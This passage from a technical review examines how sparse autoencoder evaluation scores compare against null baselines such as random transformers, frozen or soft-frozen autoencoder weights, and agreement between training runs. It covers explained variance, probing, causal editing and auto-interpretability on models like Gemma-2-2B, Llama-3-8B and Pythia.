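The autoencoders could recover the true directions from the inputs, as in the original experiment. The outputs have no known true directions because the network contains a nonlinear step, so Heap and colleagues measured how sparse the latents could be at a given level of explained variance. Latents for the inputs were much sparser on the structured data than on noise, but latents for the outputs were only slightly sparser. Heap and colleagues took this as a sign that the outputs of random networks are fairly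 sparse whatever the input.

In the same experiment with GloVe vectors, an older set of word representations, the difference between the vectors and matching noise was smaller than for the artificial data. After passing through a random network, both the vectors and the noise allowed sparser reconstructions at the same explained variance.

However, a reconstruction can be sparser without there being more sparse features. Random weights stretch some directions in activation space and shrink others, which concentrates the variance in fewer directions. Passing evenly spread noise through a square random matrix concentrates its variance as much as if the noise occupied about half as many dimensions. An autoencoder can then explain the same share of the variance with fewer latents, even though the noise contains no features. This effect may account for part of the result.

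Heap and colleagues leave open which cause matters most. Extra sparsity could help explain why autoencoders reconstruct random networks' activations well. It can't explain why the autoencoders' latents match words, because a text-based description of a latent can be accurate only if its activation depends on something in the text. Stable token vectors are the more likely cause of those matches.

### Why chess and Othello gave a different result

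Board reconstruction almost vanished for the random chess network. This differs from the language result mainly because the two scores define success differently. A feature can earn a good auto-interpretability score for any pattern that words can describe, such as firing on the word "vegetables". Board reconstruction is measured against a target that is fixed in advance and depends on the whole sequence of moves.

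The choice of token also mattered. The researchers measured activations at the full stop that always comes just before White's move in the chess text. A latent that responded only to the current character would therefore fire in every position or in none, so it could not reveal where the pieces were.

In Othello, the current token does contain some information, because it names the square where the opponent has just placed a disc. Suppose a random network's latents reveal that disc and no others. With n discs on the board, precision is 1, recall is 1/n, and the F1 score for that position is

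2 / (n + 1)

Averaged over a game, this is about 0.08, the same as the random Othello network's score for board reconstruction. Information about the last move would be enough to produce that score, though the network may have produced it from other information.

Researchers could design a similar test for language. They could choose a property that depends on many earlier words, such as whether a quotation is still open, and measure it only at commas. The current token would then not help, so a random network should do badly unless it happened to preserve enough of the context. Auto-interpretability scores might also be high for a random chess network, since latents for single characters such as "N" would be easy to explain.

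### Are the latents real features of the data?

One reply to Heap and colleagues is that the random networks' latents are real features of the data rather than the model. In the *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* thread, a respondent was unsurprised that autoencoders would learn features of the data. The noise control supports this reply, because the interpretable latents disappeared when words no longer had stable vectors.

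But many of these features are trivial. A dictionary could have one latent per token, with the token's embedding as the latent's decoder direction. It would perfectly reconstruct the activations that enter the first layer, with an L0 of 1 and an obvious explanation for every latent. It would need no training, and we would learn nothing from it beyond the list of tokens. High scores on a random network are compatible with latents that represent little more than the current token.

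An accurate explanation does not guarantee that a latent tracks a single meaningful property of the text. One latent from the fully re-randomized network fired on both "audio" and "laid", which share no obvious property. It still scored 0.978, because its explanation mentioned both words and a judge could therefore predict where it fired. The trained network had a similar latent in its first layer, which fired on words beginning with "inst" or "intim" and scored 0.970.

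The reply also doesn't apply to every single-token latent in a trained network. Bricken and colleagues found latents in a small dictionary that fired on the token "P" at the start of a word. In larger dictionaries, these split into many latents for "P" in different contexts, with different effects on the model's predictions. A latent that looks like a simple token detector can therefore be a coarse summary of things the model has learned. Similar latents in random networks make this harder to establish but don't rule it out.

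To separate the model's contribution from the data's, Bricken and colleagues examined how latents affect the output. An autoencoder is trained only on activations, without information about later layers, so if a latent's effect on predictions fits the text on which it fires, the match must come from the model. For the trained one-layer model, they gave Claude an explanation of each latent and asked whether particular tokens were among those the latent made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

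We would expect this score to be close to 50% for a fully random network, because the weights that turn activations into predictions have no learned relation to the latents. The partly re-randomized Pythia networks might score higher, since they keep the trained output matrix and embeddings. An alternative is to keep the trained network intact and randomize parts of the autoencoder, as Korznikov and colleagues did.

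## Autoencoders with random parts trained on real models

A null-model test that randomizes only part of the autoencoder and uses a trained language model measures how much the autoencoder's own training contributes to its score. The activations still contain what the language model has learned, so a partly random autoencoder can score well without having learned much itself.

### Three frozen baselines

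Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines that each restrict either the encoder weights or the decoder directions:

- The frozen decoder has random decoder directions that never change. The encoder still learns freely, so it can learn which of these directions to combine for each input.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder weights that never change, so each latent measures the activations along a random direction. Training can still adjust the threshold for firing and all of the decoder directions.
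- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions that can move, provided that each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. After every training step, the method moves any direction that has gone too far back to this limit. The encoder learns freely.

The reasoning was that an autoencoder is meant to learn both directions and firing patterns, so if a score reflects learned features, a fully trained autoencoder should score much better than one in which either is random.

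The random weights came from two distributions. Uniform weights favour no direction in activation space. Covariance-matched weights follow a normal distribution with the covariance of real activations, estimated from 100,000 tokens, so they point more often in directions along which the activations vary. Covariance matching makes the baseline less random, because it uses information about the trained model.

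The main experiments used BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders on the residual stream at layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and at layer 16 of Meta's Llama-3-8B, which has 32. The autoencoders had 32 latents per residual stream dimension (73,728 for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama) and were trained on 500 million tokens of web text. The baselines and the fully trained autoencoders used the same settings and order of data. L0 ranged from 80 to 320, and the most detailed comparison used an L0 of 160 and three random seeds.

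### Results for each baseline

The abstract gives 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders on auto-interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. The baseline figures do not all come from the same baseline. These are the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
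|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, uniform | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder, uniform | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Frozen encoder, covariance-matched | 0.112 | 0.609 | 0.682 | 0.400 |

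The covariance-matched frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.554 on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing but only 0.659 on probing. No baseline in the table came close to the fully trained autoencoder on both. Choosing the best of five baselines separately for each score also slightly overstates their performance, since every average contains some random error.

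JumpReLU gave similar results at this layer, with two main differences. The uniform frozen decoder almost matched the fully trained autoencoder on probing with one latent (0.702 versus 0.704), and the uniform frozen encoder had a higher explained variance (0.609).

The BatchTopK results for the other two layers were:

| Autoencoder | Gemma layer 19: explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Causal editing | Llama layer 16: explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Causal editing |
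|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.887 | 0.806 | 0.512 | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.533 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform | 0.404 | 0.709 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.709 | 0.486 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched | 0.555 | 0.730 | 0.493 | 0.426 | 0.689 | 0.491 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, uniform | 0.812 | 0.758 | 0.509 | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.519 |
| Frozen encoder, uniform | 0.562 | 0.722 | 0.492 | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.492 |
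| Frozen encoder, covariance-matched | 0.523 | 0.638 | 0.491 | 0.408 | 0.681 | 0.482 |

### How close the baselines came

Fully trained autoencoders did significantly better than the baselines in most of Korznikov and colleagues' comparisons, although the paper describes the baselines as matching them. Two architectures, three layers and five baselines gave 30 comparisons for each score. The fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on probing with one latent and in 20 on causal editing. The paper reports that roughly a quarter of the probing and editing comparisons were not significant, but the counts give 19 of 60, or nearly a third.

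A difference that is not significant can still be real, especially with only three seeds. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03, which is typical of the probing results for fully trained autoencoders, a gap must be about 0.05 to be significant in the same test. The fully trained autoencoder had the higher average in all 30 comparisons on probing and in 28 of 30 on editing. Both exceptions were soft-frozen decoders at layer 12 of Gemma, so "match" is accurate for the soft-frozen baseline on editing.

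Probing with five latents showed a clearer difference between the autoencoders. The paper does not report significance for this setting, but applying its test to the published averages and standard deviations shows that fully trained autoencoders did significantly better in 28 of 30 comparisons, though one of those results was barely significant. The two exceptions were comparisons with soft-frozen decoders in Llama.

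One possible objection to the experiment is that an autoencoder might represent concepts with groups of latents instead of single ones. Korznikov and colleagues reply that with five latents, the best baseline was only 3.0–7.9% worse than the fully trained autoencoder, and that researchers usually label and edit latents one at a time. But a figure caption in the same paper describes these gaps as larger and suggests that learned representations combine several features better, and the significance calculation supports the caption.

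The auto-interpretability scores come from a single run, so noise is harder to judge. Chanin evaluated one Gemma autoencoder five times with different seeds. He estimated that two single evaluations must differ by at least 0.016 on auto-interpretability, and 0.035 on SAEBench's original probing test with one latent, for the difference to be reliable. Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 latents instead of SAEBench's 1,000, which alone would raise the auto-interpretability threshold to about 0.036. They also used more passages per latent, which would lower it. A gap of 0.03 on auto-interpretability could therefore be noise.

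On causal editing, Chanin's repeated evaluations had a standard deviation of 0.001, while the fully trained BatchTopK autoencoders at layer 12 had a standard deviation of 0.049 across seeds. These figures come from different autoencoders, but the gap suggests that most of the variation across seeds comes from training rather than evaluation. The BatchTopK autoencoders had nearly identical explained variance, so autoencoders from different training runs can reconstruct about equally well and still differ noticeably in how well they support edits.

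### What each score gives for no learning

A gap between two scores is hard to interpret without knowing what an autoencoder would score if it had learned nothing. For explained variance, the earlier formula for a random dictionary, kq / (kq + 1 − q), estimates this baseline, where k is the number of active latents and q is the average squared cosine between an input and its k closest directions. With k = 160 and 73,728 uniform random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, q is about 0.0043 and the estimate is 0.41. With the same k and 131,072 directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions, q is about 0.0027 and the estimate is 0.30.

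The frozen decoders with uniform directions scored 0.40–0.46 in Gemma and 0.27–0.29 in Llama, very close to these estimates. They reconstructed the activations about as well as an untrained rule that adds up the 160 closest random directions. An explained variance of 0.43 therefore doesn't show that the autoencoder has found anything, but the fully trained autoencoder's 0.85 is far above what random directions can achieve.

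Explained variance can mislead researchers who compare architectures. Soft-frozen BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed about as well as a fully trained autoencoder of the older ReLU design, so researchers could not tell from this score alone whether the decoder directions had been free to move.

Random guessing scores 0.5 on sparse probing. SAEBench provides a stricter baseline, an accuracy of 0.65 for single raw entries of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, with no autoencoder. The uniform frozen encoder scored 0.638 at layer 12, no better than the raw entries, and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.659, barely better. The frozen decoders reached 0.669 and 0.692, compared with 0.721 for full training. The baseline comes from a separate experiment, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 means little, but it suggests that the probing test's useful range is much narrower than 0.5 to 1.

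Korznikov and colleagues attribute the high probing scores to the size of the dictionary, since some of tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance. A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that a concept splits the inputs into two equal groups along one direction, and that the activations vary equally along D directions. The best of 73,728 random directions then has a correlation of about r = 4.3/√D with the concept, and a simple cut-off on it classifies a share of inputs correctly equal to

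Φ(r / √(1 − r²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If D were 2,304, the best latent would be right only 54% of the time. But if most of the variation were in 170 directions, it would be right 64% of the time, which is about the frozen encoder's score. Real activations do vary much more along some directions than others, so chance matches could plausibly explain its result.

Causal editing has the smallest gap between the scores of failed and fully trained autoencoders. In Llama, the covariance-matched frozen decoder with JumpReLU failed completely in all three runs, with an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing accuracy of 0.500, so its latents carried no usable information. It still scored 0.485 on editing, 92% of the fully trained autoencoder's 0.527.

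The baselines' raw scores look similar, but they look very different when measured from 0.485 instead of zero. The uniform frozen decoder, also at 0.485, closed none of the gap to the fully trained autoencoder. The uniform frozen encoder, at 0.498, closed 31% of it, and the soft-frozen decoder, at 0.521, closed 86%. These percentages are approximate because the whole gap is only 0.042.

An edit that changes nothing gets an editing score of 0.5, so even a useless dictionary gets a seemingly high score. At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, even the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51–0.53, so a baseline that matches them there does little better than no edit at all. One possible reason for these low scores is that the model has already copied facts about the city to later tokens by these layers, so editing the city's own token has little effect.

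Layer 12 of Gemma is more informative because the fully trained autoencoders scored 0.72 there. The frozen decoders scored 0.55–0.59, not far above 0.5. The uniform frozen encoders did better, at 0.62–0.64, and the soft-frozen decoders did as well as the fully trained autoencoders. The covariance-matched frozen encoders scored only 0.40–0.42. Scores below 0.5 are possible because a poor reconstruction can also damage the attributes that should stay the same.

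### Scores that use only the encoder

The auto-interpretability score depends directly only on the encoder, which is fully trained even when the decoder is frozen or soft-frozen. The random decoder can affect the score only by changing what the encoder learns, so a high score is much less surprising than it seems. The main text of the paper reports 0.88 for the soft-frozen BatchTopK autoencoder and 0.90 for the fully trained one, which suggests that the abstract's comparison also uses a baseline with a trained encoder.

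The frozen encoder is the harder test. Korznikov and colleagues report that roughly 30% of its latents in the BatchTopK version scored above 0.7. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and judged 100 passages per latent, half of them activating. With a useless description, it would judge about 50 correctly, with a standard deviation of 5, so hardly any latents would score above 0.7 by luck. Some random directions in a trained model's activation space therefore respond to patterns that words can describe.

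However, the fully trained autoencoder did far better on this measure. Scores cannot exceed 1, so if a share s of an autoencoder's latents score 0.7 or less, its average is at most 1 − 0.3s. The fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90, so at least two-thirds of its latents scored above 0.7. By the same formula, the frozen encoder's average was at most about 0.79. The paper's own data therefore indicate that auto-interpretability does distinguish a trained encoder from a random one, at least with BatchTopK at this layer.

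This result fits the earlier experiments on random transformers. The autoencoder in those experiments was fully trained, so its encoder could learn to recognize individual tokens even though the transformer had learned nothing. A random encoder cannot adapt to regularities in the activations. Auto-interpretability seems to measure whether the encoder has found regular patterns, but not whether those patterns reflect anything the language model learned.

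Korznikov and colleagues also read the passages for some of the best latents from the soft-frozen decoder and frozen encoder. The descriptions of these latents included "terms related to measurements and quantities" and words expressing kindness. These were the highest-scoring latents from a sample of 200, so they show that the baselines contain such latents, but not that such latents are typical.

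In a separate comparison, the researchers took existing autoencoders for four layers of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and compared them with untrained ones whose weights were entirely random. For latents that fired on fewer than 0.1% of inputs, they looked at images that activated the latents to different degrees. Some latents from the trained autoencoders at layers 3 and 9 were clearer, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and the difference from the random autoencoders was not always sharp. The researchers did not score the latents, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

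### Edits with many latents

Causal editing uses the decoder, so the soft-frozen decoder's good result needs a different explanation, possibly that an edit does not depend on any single latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) applied SAEBench's mask training to autoencoders with about 65,000 latents, also at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For the country of a city, the mask selected 2,828 latents in the TopK autoencoder, 3,654 in the Matryoshka and 12,900 in the ReLU.

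Most of these latents are inactive on any one city, but a single edit could still change many at once. Errors in their individual directions might then partly cancel, and the mask can leave out latents that cause unwanted changes. An autoencoder could therefore have a good editing score even if none of its latents represented "country". But all of the baselines have this flexibility, and the frozen decoders did much worse than the soft-frozen ones, so the soft-frozen decoders' scores must also depend on what their directions learned.

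### How random the soft-frozen decoder is

A cosine similarity of 0.8 may sound like a tight limit, but it leaves considerable freedom. If r is a latent's starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it, the latent can move to

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

The new direction has length one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and its cosine with u is 0.6. Training can set u freely, so every latent can gain a component of 0.6 along a feature orthogonal to its starting direction.

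The closest of 73,728 random directions in this space has a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given feature. A latent that starts there can rotate up to 37 degrees towards the feature and reach a cosine of about 0.67. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore contain directions much closer to true features than a random dictionary would, even though these directions remain closer to their starting points than to the features.

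Korznikov and colleagues argue the opposite, using the same exponential bound as for chance matches in the synthetic data. In 2,304 dimensions, the probability that a given feature has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a latent's starting direction is at most about 6 × 10⁻³²¹. The probability that it does so with any of the 73,728 latents is at most about 5 × 10⁻³¹⁶. They conclude that the soft-frozen decoder is very unlikely to align with arbitrary features more than its random start already does, and that its scores must come from efficiently combining nearly fixed random directions.

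The bound is correct, but it applies only to features that a latent could represent exactly. It does not rule out partial alignment, and a cosine of 0.6 is about 29 standard deviations above the average for two random directions in this space. The best available cosine for a typical feature is about 0.67, so the feature would not count as recovered under the 0.8 threshold used in the same paper's synthetic experiment. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore fail that criterion and still be far from random.

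The researchers also tried stricter limits, using BatchTopK at layer 12. In this table, the last row comes from their main results, and the second column is calculated as √(1 − τ²):

| Minimum cosine with start, τ | Largest new component | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | No limit | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
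| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen decoder, uniform) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues compared the first four rows and emphasized that probing and editing scores stay largely stable as the limit tightens. In the last row, where the decoder is completely frozen, the editing score is 0.562. Allowing a new component of only 0.31 raises it to 0.681, which is 75% of the distance to the fully trained autoencoder, and closes 62% of the gap in explained variance. If the random starting directions were responsible for the good scores, the frozen decoder should have done about as well. Even the strictest limit allows alignment well above the chance level of 0.09.

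Probing does not follow this pattern, and the completely frozen decoder scores slightly higher than the soft-frozen ones. Probing uses only the latents' values, so how far the decoder is allowed to move can affect the probing score only by changing how the encoder trains.

The learned component could be turning the latents towards the directions along which activations vary most, rather than towards individual features. The covariance-matched frozen decoder partially tests this, because its directions are already weighted towards those of high variance. It explained more variance than the uniform version (0.570 compared with 0.430), but its editing score was no better. Information about overall variance therefore seems to help reconstruction more than editing, and the soft-frozen decoder probably learned something more specific. Comparing its learned components with the fully trained autoencoder's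 directions, after removing the starting directions that the two share, would help identify what it learned.

### The lazy-training hypothesis

The idea for the soft-frozen decoder came from watching a JumpReLU autoencoder train. After 5% of the training steps, its explained variance was already 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most decoder directions had moved little from their starting points. At 10%, explained variance was 0.82, and most decoder directions had a cosine similarity near 0.8 with their starting directions. Korznikov and colleagues proposed that autoencoders may be in a lazy-training regime, in which small adjustments to random weights greatly reduce the loss without leading to the discovery of new directions.

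They hypothesize that this works because the encoder learns to select, in a single step, a few directions from a large random dictionary that together approximate the input. They say they have not confirmed this.

The same geometry weakens the evidence for this view. A cosine of 0.8 after a tenth of training means that a typical direction has already acquired a new component of 0.6. The published measurements don't cover the remaining 90% of training, so they don't establish how far the directions finally move. Explained variance also rises from 0.82 to 0.86 in that time, which reduces the unexplained part by over a fifth, from 0.18 to 0.14.

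In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained autoencoders on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. The reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but the decoder directions from different runs continued to become more similar for over 1,000 epochs. This is consistent with a fast early phase in which the autoencoder reconstructs its inputs using roughly random directions, but it is evidence that the autoencoder continues to learn better directions after that phase. Liu reports the same pattern in Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters.

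Other scores can get worse during training. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka autoencoders at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B on 1.5 billion tokens and saved 28 snapshots of each. With 500 latents deleted, the scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell during training. These tests would therefore give an early snapshot a higher score than the finished autoencoder, which is a worse failure than giving a frozen baseline the same score as the finished one. Probing on 113 datasets, by contrast, distinguished the four autoencoders well throughout training.

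### A critique of evaluation

Korznikov and colleagues narrowed their conclusion about language models when they revised the paper, as they did with the synthetic experiment. They ended the first version's abstract by suggesting that sparse autoencoders "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the ICML version's abstract, they instead conclude that current metrics are insufficient to certify that autoencoders have learned meaningful features. In the revised text, they call their findings "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs".

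The revised conclusion is better supported, because a baseline's good scores don't directly show what a fully trained autoencoder has learned. Some later readers still hold the stronger interpretation. Hoang and colleagues, who do not repeat the experiment, cite it as a reason to doubt whether autoencoders can learn meaningful features. They describe the frozen baselines as comparable on editing and probing, without distinguishing between the variants.

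For future work on autoencoders, Korznikov and colleagues propose a protocol with four steps:

1. Train all three baselines alongside the new autoencoder with the same data and settings, using covariance-matched directions for the frozen decoder and uniform ones for the other two.
2. Evaluate all of them on whichever scores are meant to show that the new autoencoder has learned meaningful features.
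3. Use several seeds where possible, to check that the gaps are stable.
4. Interpret the gap on each score separately instead of giving a single verdict of pass or fail.

They argue that if a new architecture substantially outperforms the baselines, this is stronger evidence that it has learned real features. The main drawback is the extra computation. Each of their autoencoders took about 12 hours to train on one A100 graphics processor, so three baselines with three seeds each would add about 108 hours to the 36 needed for three seeds of the new autoencoder.

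The fourth step matters because each baseline tests different scores. A frozen decoder is a weak test for auto-interpretability and probing, which do not use the decoder, while a frozen encoder is a real test for both. The protocol would be more informative if researchers also reported the score of a dictionary that contains no information. A gap of 0.04 on editing is small at layer 12 of Gemma but covers the whole useful range in Llama.

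Researchers would also need to check that the baselines had trained properly. The protocol recommends covariance-matched directions for the frozen decoder, but that configuration failed completely with JumpReLU in Llama. Any autoencoder that worked at all would outperform that baseline on reconstruction and probing, so beating it would not be evidence of learned features.

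## Agreement between training runs compared with chance

If a language model has a definite set of features and autoencoders find them, autoencoders trained from different random starting weights should find the same features. This test requires only a second training run, not a list of the true features. Each run's starting weights depend on a number called the random seed, so researchers often call the runs seeds.

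### Matching latents between two runs

The order of the latents in an autoencoder is arbitrary, so latent 500 in one run has no special relation to latent 500 in another. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) matches latents between runs using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Suppose latent A₁ in one run has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with latents B₁ and B₂ in the other, and A₂ has similarities of 0.8 and 0.1. Both A₁ and A₂ are closest to B₁, but the algorithm pairs A₁ with B₂ and A₂ with B₁, because 0.8 + 0.8 is more than 0.9 + 0.1.

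Paulo and Belrose computed one pairing from the encoder weights and another from the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Matching each latent to its nearest neighbour instead left the fraction of shared latents almost unchanged.

### How many latents reappear

The main experiment used TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M. The runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their seeds. Two runs shared 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents, the share was 30%. Larger dictionaries and higher values of k reduced agreement, and longer training increased it.

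With nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each other run, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would have had no counterpart. So some latents reappear in nearly every run, while others almost never do.

Latents found in more runs had better auto-interpretability scores on average, but latents with good scores did not always reappear. One latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.865. The latent matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

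Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs had a decoder direction with a similarity of 0.7 or more to it, and unstable if at most 5% did. They also compared architectures, all with 16,384 latents:

| Architecture | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
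|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |

Raising k improved reconstruction but made the latents less reproducible. The ReLU autoencoder was the most stable and had the worst reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU autoencoders agreed more than TopK ones. In the conference version of their paper (2026), they suggest that TopK's abrupt cut-off may make it easier for runs to reach different solutions.

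Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, found the opposite order on Pythia-160M. TopK and BatchTopK had the highest agreement of seven architectures, and TopK's average similarity was about 0.80. Song and colleagues chose each architecture's settings to maximize agreement. They also averaged over all latents, which lowered the ReLU autoencoders' average because many of their latents were rarely active. The ranking of architectures seems to depend on the settings and the measure.

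### What unrelated dictionaries would score

Two random dictionaries with 32,768 latents in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions would have an average similarity of about 0.15. This chance level hardly affects a count of latents with similarity above 0.7, but it matters for averages. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, latents whose encoder and decoder pairings disagreed did not count as shared, but their average similarity was 0.33, more than twice the chance level.

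However, a baseline of uniformly random directions may be too easy to beat. Activations vary mostly along some directions, and training draws both dictionaries towards these. If all the latents lay in the same 200 dimensions, the chance level would be about 0.29 instead of 0.15. Two runs could then beat the uniform baseline by learning these high-variance directions, without learning any of the same features.

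Dividing by the chance level also makes results hard to compare. Liu reports a final similarity of 0.73 for the small arithmetic transformer, which is 2.44 times the chance level. For Pythia-410M, Liu reports 4.3 to 4.7 times chance. Chance in Pythia's 1,024 dimensions is only about 0.1 for a few thousand latents, so the actual similarity must be close to 0.5, which is lower than the arithmetic transformer's despite the higher ratio.

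A frozen decoder would score at chance on this test because its directions don't change during training, so they cannot become more similar across runs. Soft-frozen decoders would score higher. If two latents from different runs each gained a component of 0.6 along the same feature, and their starting directions were unrelated, their cosine similarity would be 0.6², or 0.36. That is well above chance but too low for the latents to count as shared. Agreement between runs could therefore distinguish these baselines from full training better than causal editing did.

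### Reconstruction settles before the dictionary

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every agreement score with the score random dictionaries would get on the same measure. It also treats comparisons between pairs of runs as dependent, because different pairs can share a run. Nine runs form 36 pairs, and each run belongs to eight of them, so one unusual run can affect eight results.

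When training used limited computation and a stored set of activations, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity of decoder directions between runs was still within 1.5% of chance. If chance were 0.30, for example, the similarity would be at most about 0.305. A researcher who stopped training then could therefore have a dictionary whose directions another run would match hardly better than chance.

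Longer training made the decoder directions from different runs more similar, but agreement in when latents fire and what effects they have improved more slowly. Two runs can therefore have similar directions before their latents behave alike.

The 1.5% figure does not hold for large training runs. Paulo and Belrose's autoencoders, trained on 8 billion tokens, shared 42% of their latents at a threshold far above chance. Large runs still seem to achieve good reconstruction before their dictionaries become reproducible. But more training does not remove all the disagreement. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of unstable latents fell early in training but levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

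Agreement can also be misleading early in training. One of Liu's experiments reset latents that had stopped firing, and the similarity between runs jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 before dropping below that of ordinary training, possibly because resetting methods often point these latents at poorly reconstructed inputs. If two runs used the same inputs, their latents would match before either run had learned a feature.

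### More data and nearly constant scores

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of data directly. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors from three language models and compared them with reference autoencoders trained on 500 million. The scores below are for a ReLU autoencoder with 16,384 latents on Gemma-2-2B. The last column uses Paulo and Belrose's criterion to compare ReLU autoencoders on the same model with the reference, though perhaps at a different width or sparsity:

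| Training activations | Loss recovered | Auto-interpretability | Probing, 1 latent | Causal editing | Latents shared with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.993 | 0.703 | 0.756 | 0.657 | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 0.995 | 0.704 | 0.787 | 0.653 | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 0.995 | 0.715 | 0.797 | 0.656 | 47.3% |
| 500 million | 0.995 | 0.712 | 0.805 | 0.641 | – |

Loss recovered and auto-interpretability barely changed, and causal editing was slightly worse with the most data. But probing improved by 0.049, more than the 0.035 that Chanin estimated was necessary for a reliable difference. The high loss recovered is less impressive because these autoencoders had about 1,300 to 1,400 active latents per token.

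Agreement changed more for BatchTopK. The share of latents that matched the reference rose from 2.2% with 5 million activations to 16.9% with 25 million and 28.9% with 50 million. Even at 5 million, the encoder and decoder pairings matched 66.6% of latents to the same partner, and the average decoder similarity was 0.454, against a chance level below 0.1. Most latents therefore had a recognizable counterpart whose direction was still quite different.

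These numbers probably overstate the agreement that independent seeds would show. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list as examples, the latent has the same index in both autoencoders. With at least 16,384 latents, this would almost never happen unless the runs had started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about an earlier comparison of autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, because every autoencoder in the collection started from the same seed.

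It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from data. Ghosh and colleagues write that they used each activation once and kept the number of training steps fixed. But at their batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations allow only about 2,400 steps, compared with 244,000 for the 500-million-activation reference run. If the smaller runs took fewer steps, their latents had less time to change. A second 500-million run with a new seed would show how much agreement is possible with the full data.

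### Agreement on a random network

Gerasimov and colleagues tested agreement against a null model by training autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply and most became unstable, although many still had high detection scores. Agreement therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one, which auto-interpretability would not have done reliably.

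This may depend on the size of the dictionary. Latents in random networks tend to respond to single tokens, and GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, three times the number of latents in these autoencoders. Latents from different runs may therefore respond to different tokens, or to different combinations of them. With 100,000 latents, an autoencoder could give every token its own latent, and two runs might agree closely even though the network had learned nothing. Repeating the test with a larger dictionary would show whether this happens.

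### When runs disagree about true features

Agreement between runs can be low even when every latent is correct. Suppose a model has 800 equally common features and each autoencoder has only 80 latents. If each run perfectly recovered a random 80 of the features, two runs would share only about eight, so agreement would be about 10%.

Song and colleagues used synthetic data to compare each dictionary with the true features (recovery) and with dictionaries from other runs (agreement). They scored both with the mean correlation coefficient, the same one-to-one score as in *SynthSAEBench*. With 80 latents for 800 features, agreement was 0.60, lower than the recovery of 0.75, as the example would suggest, but the latents were far from perfect.

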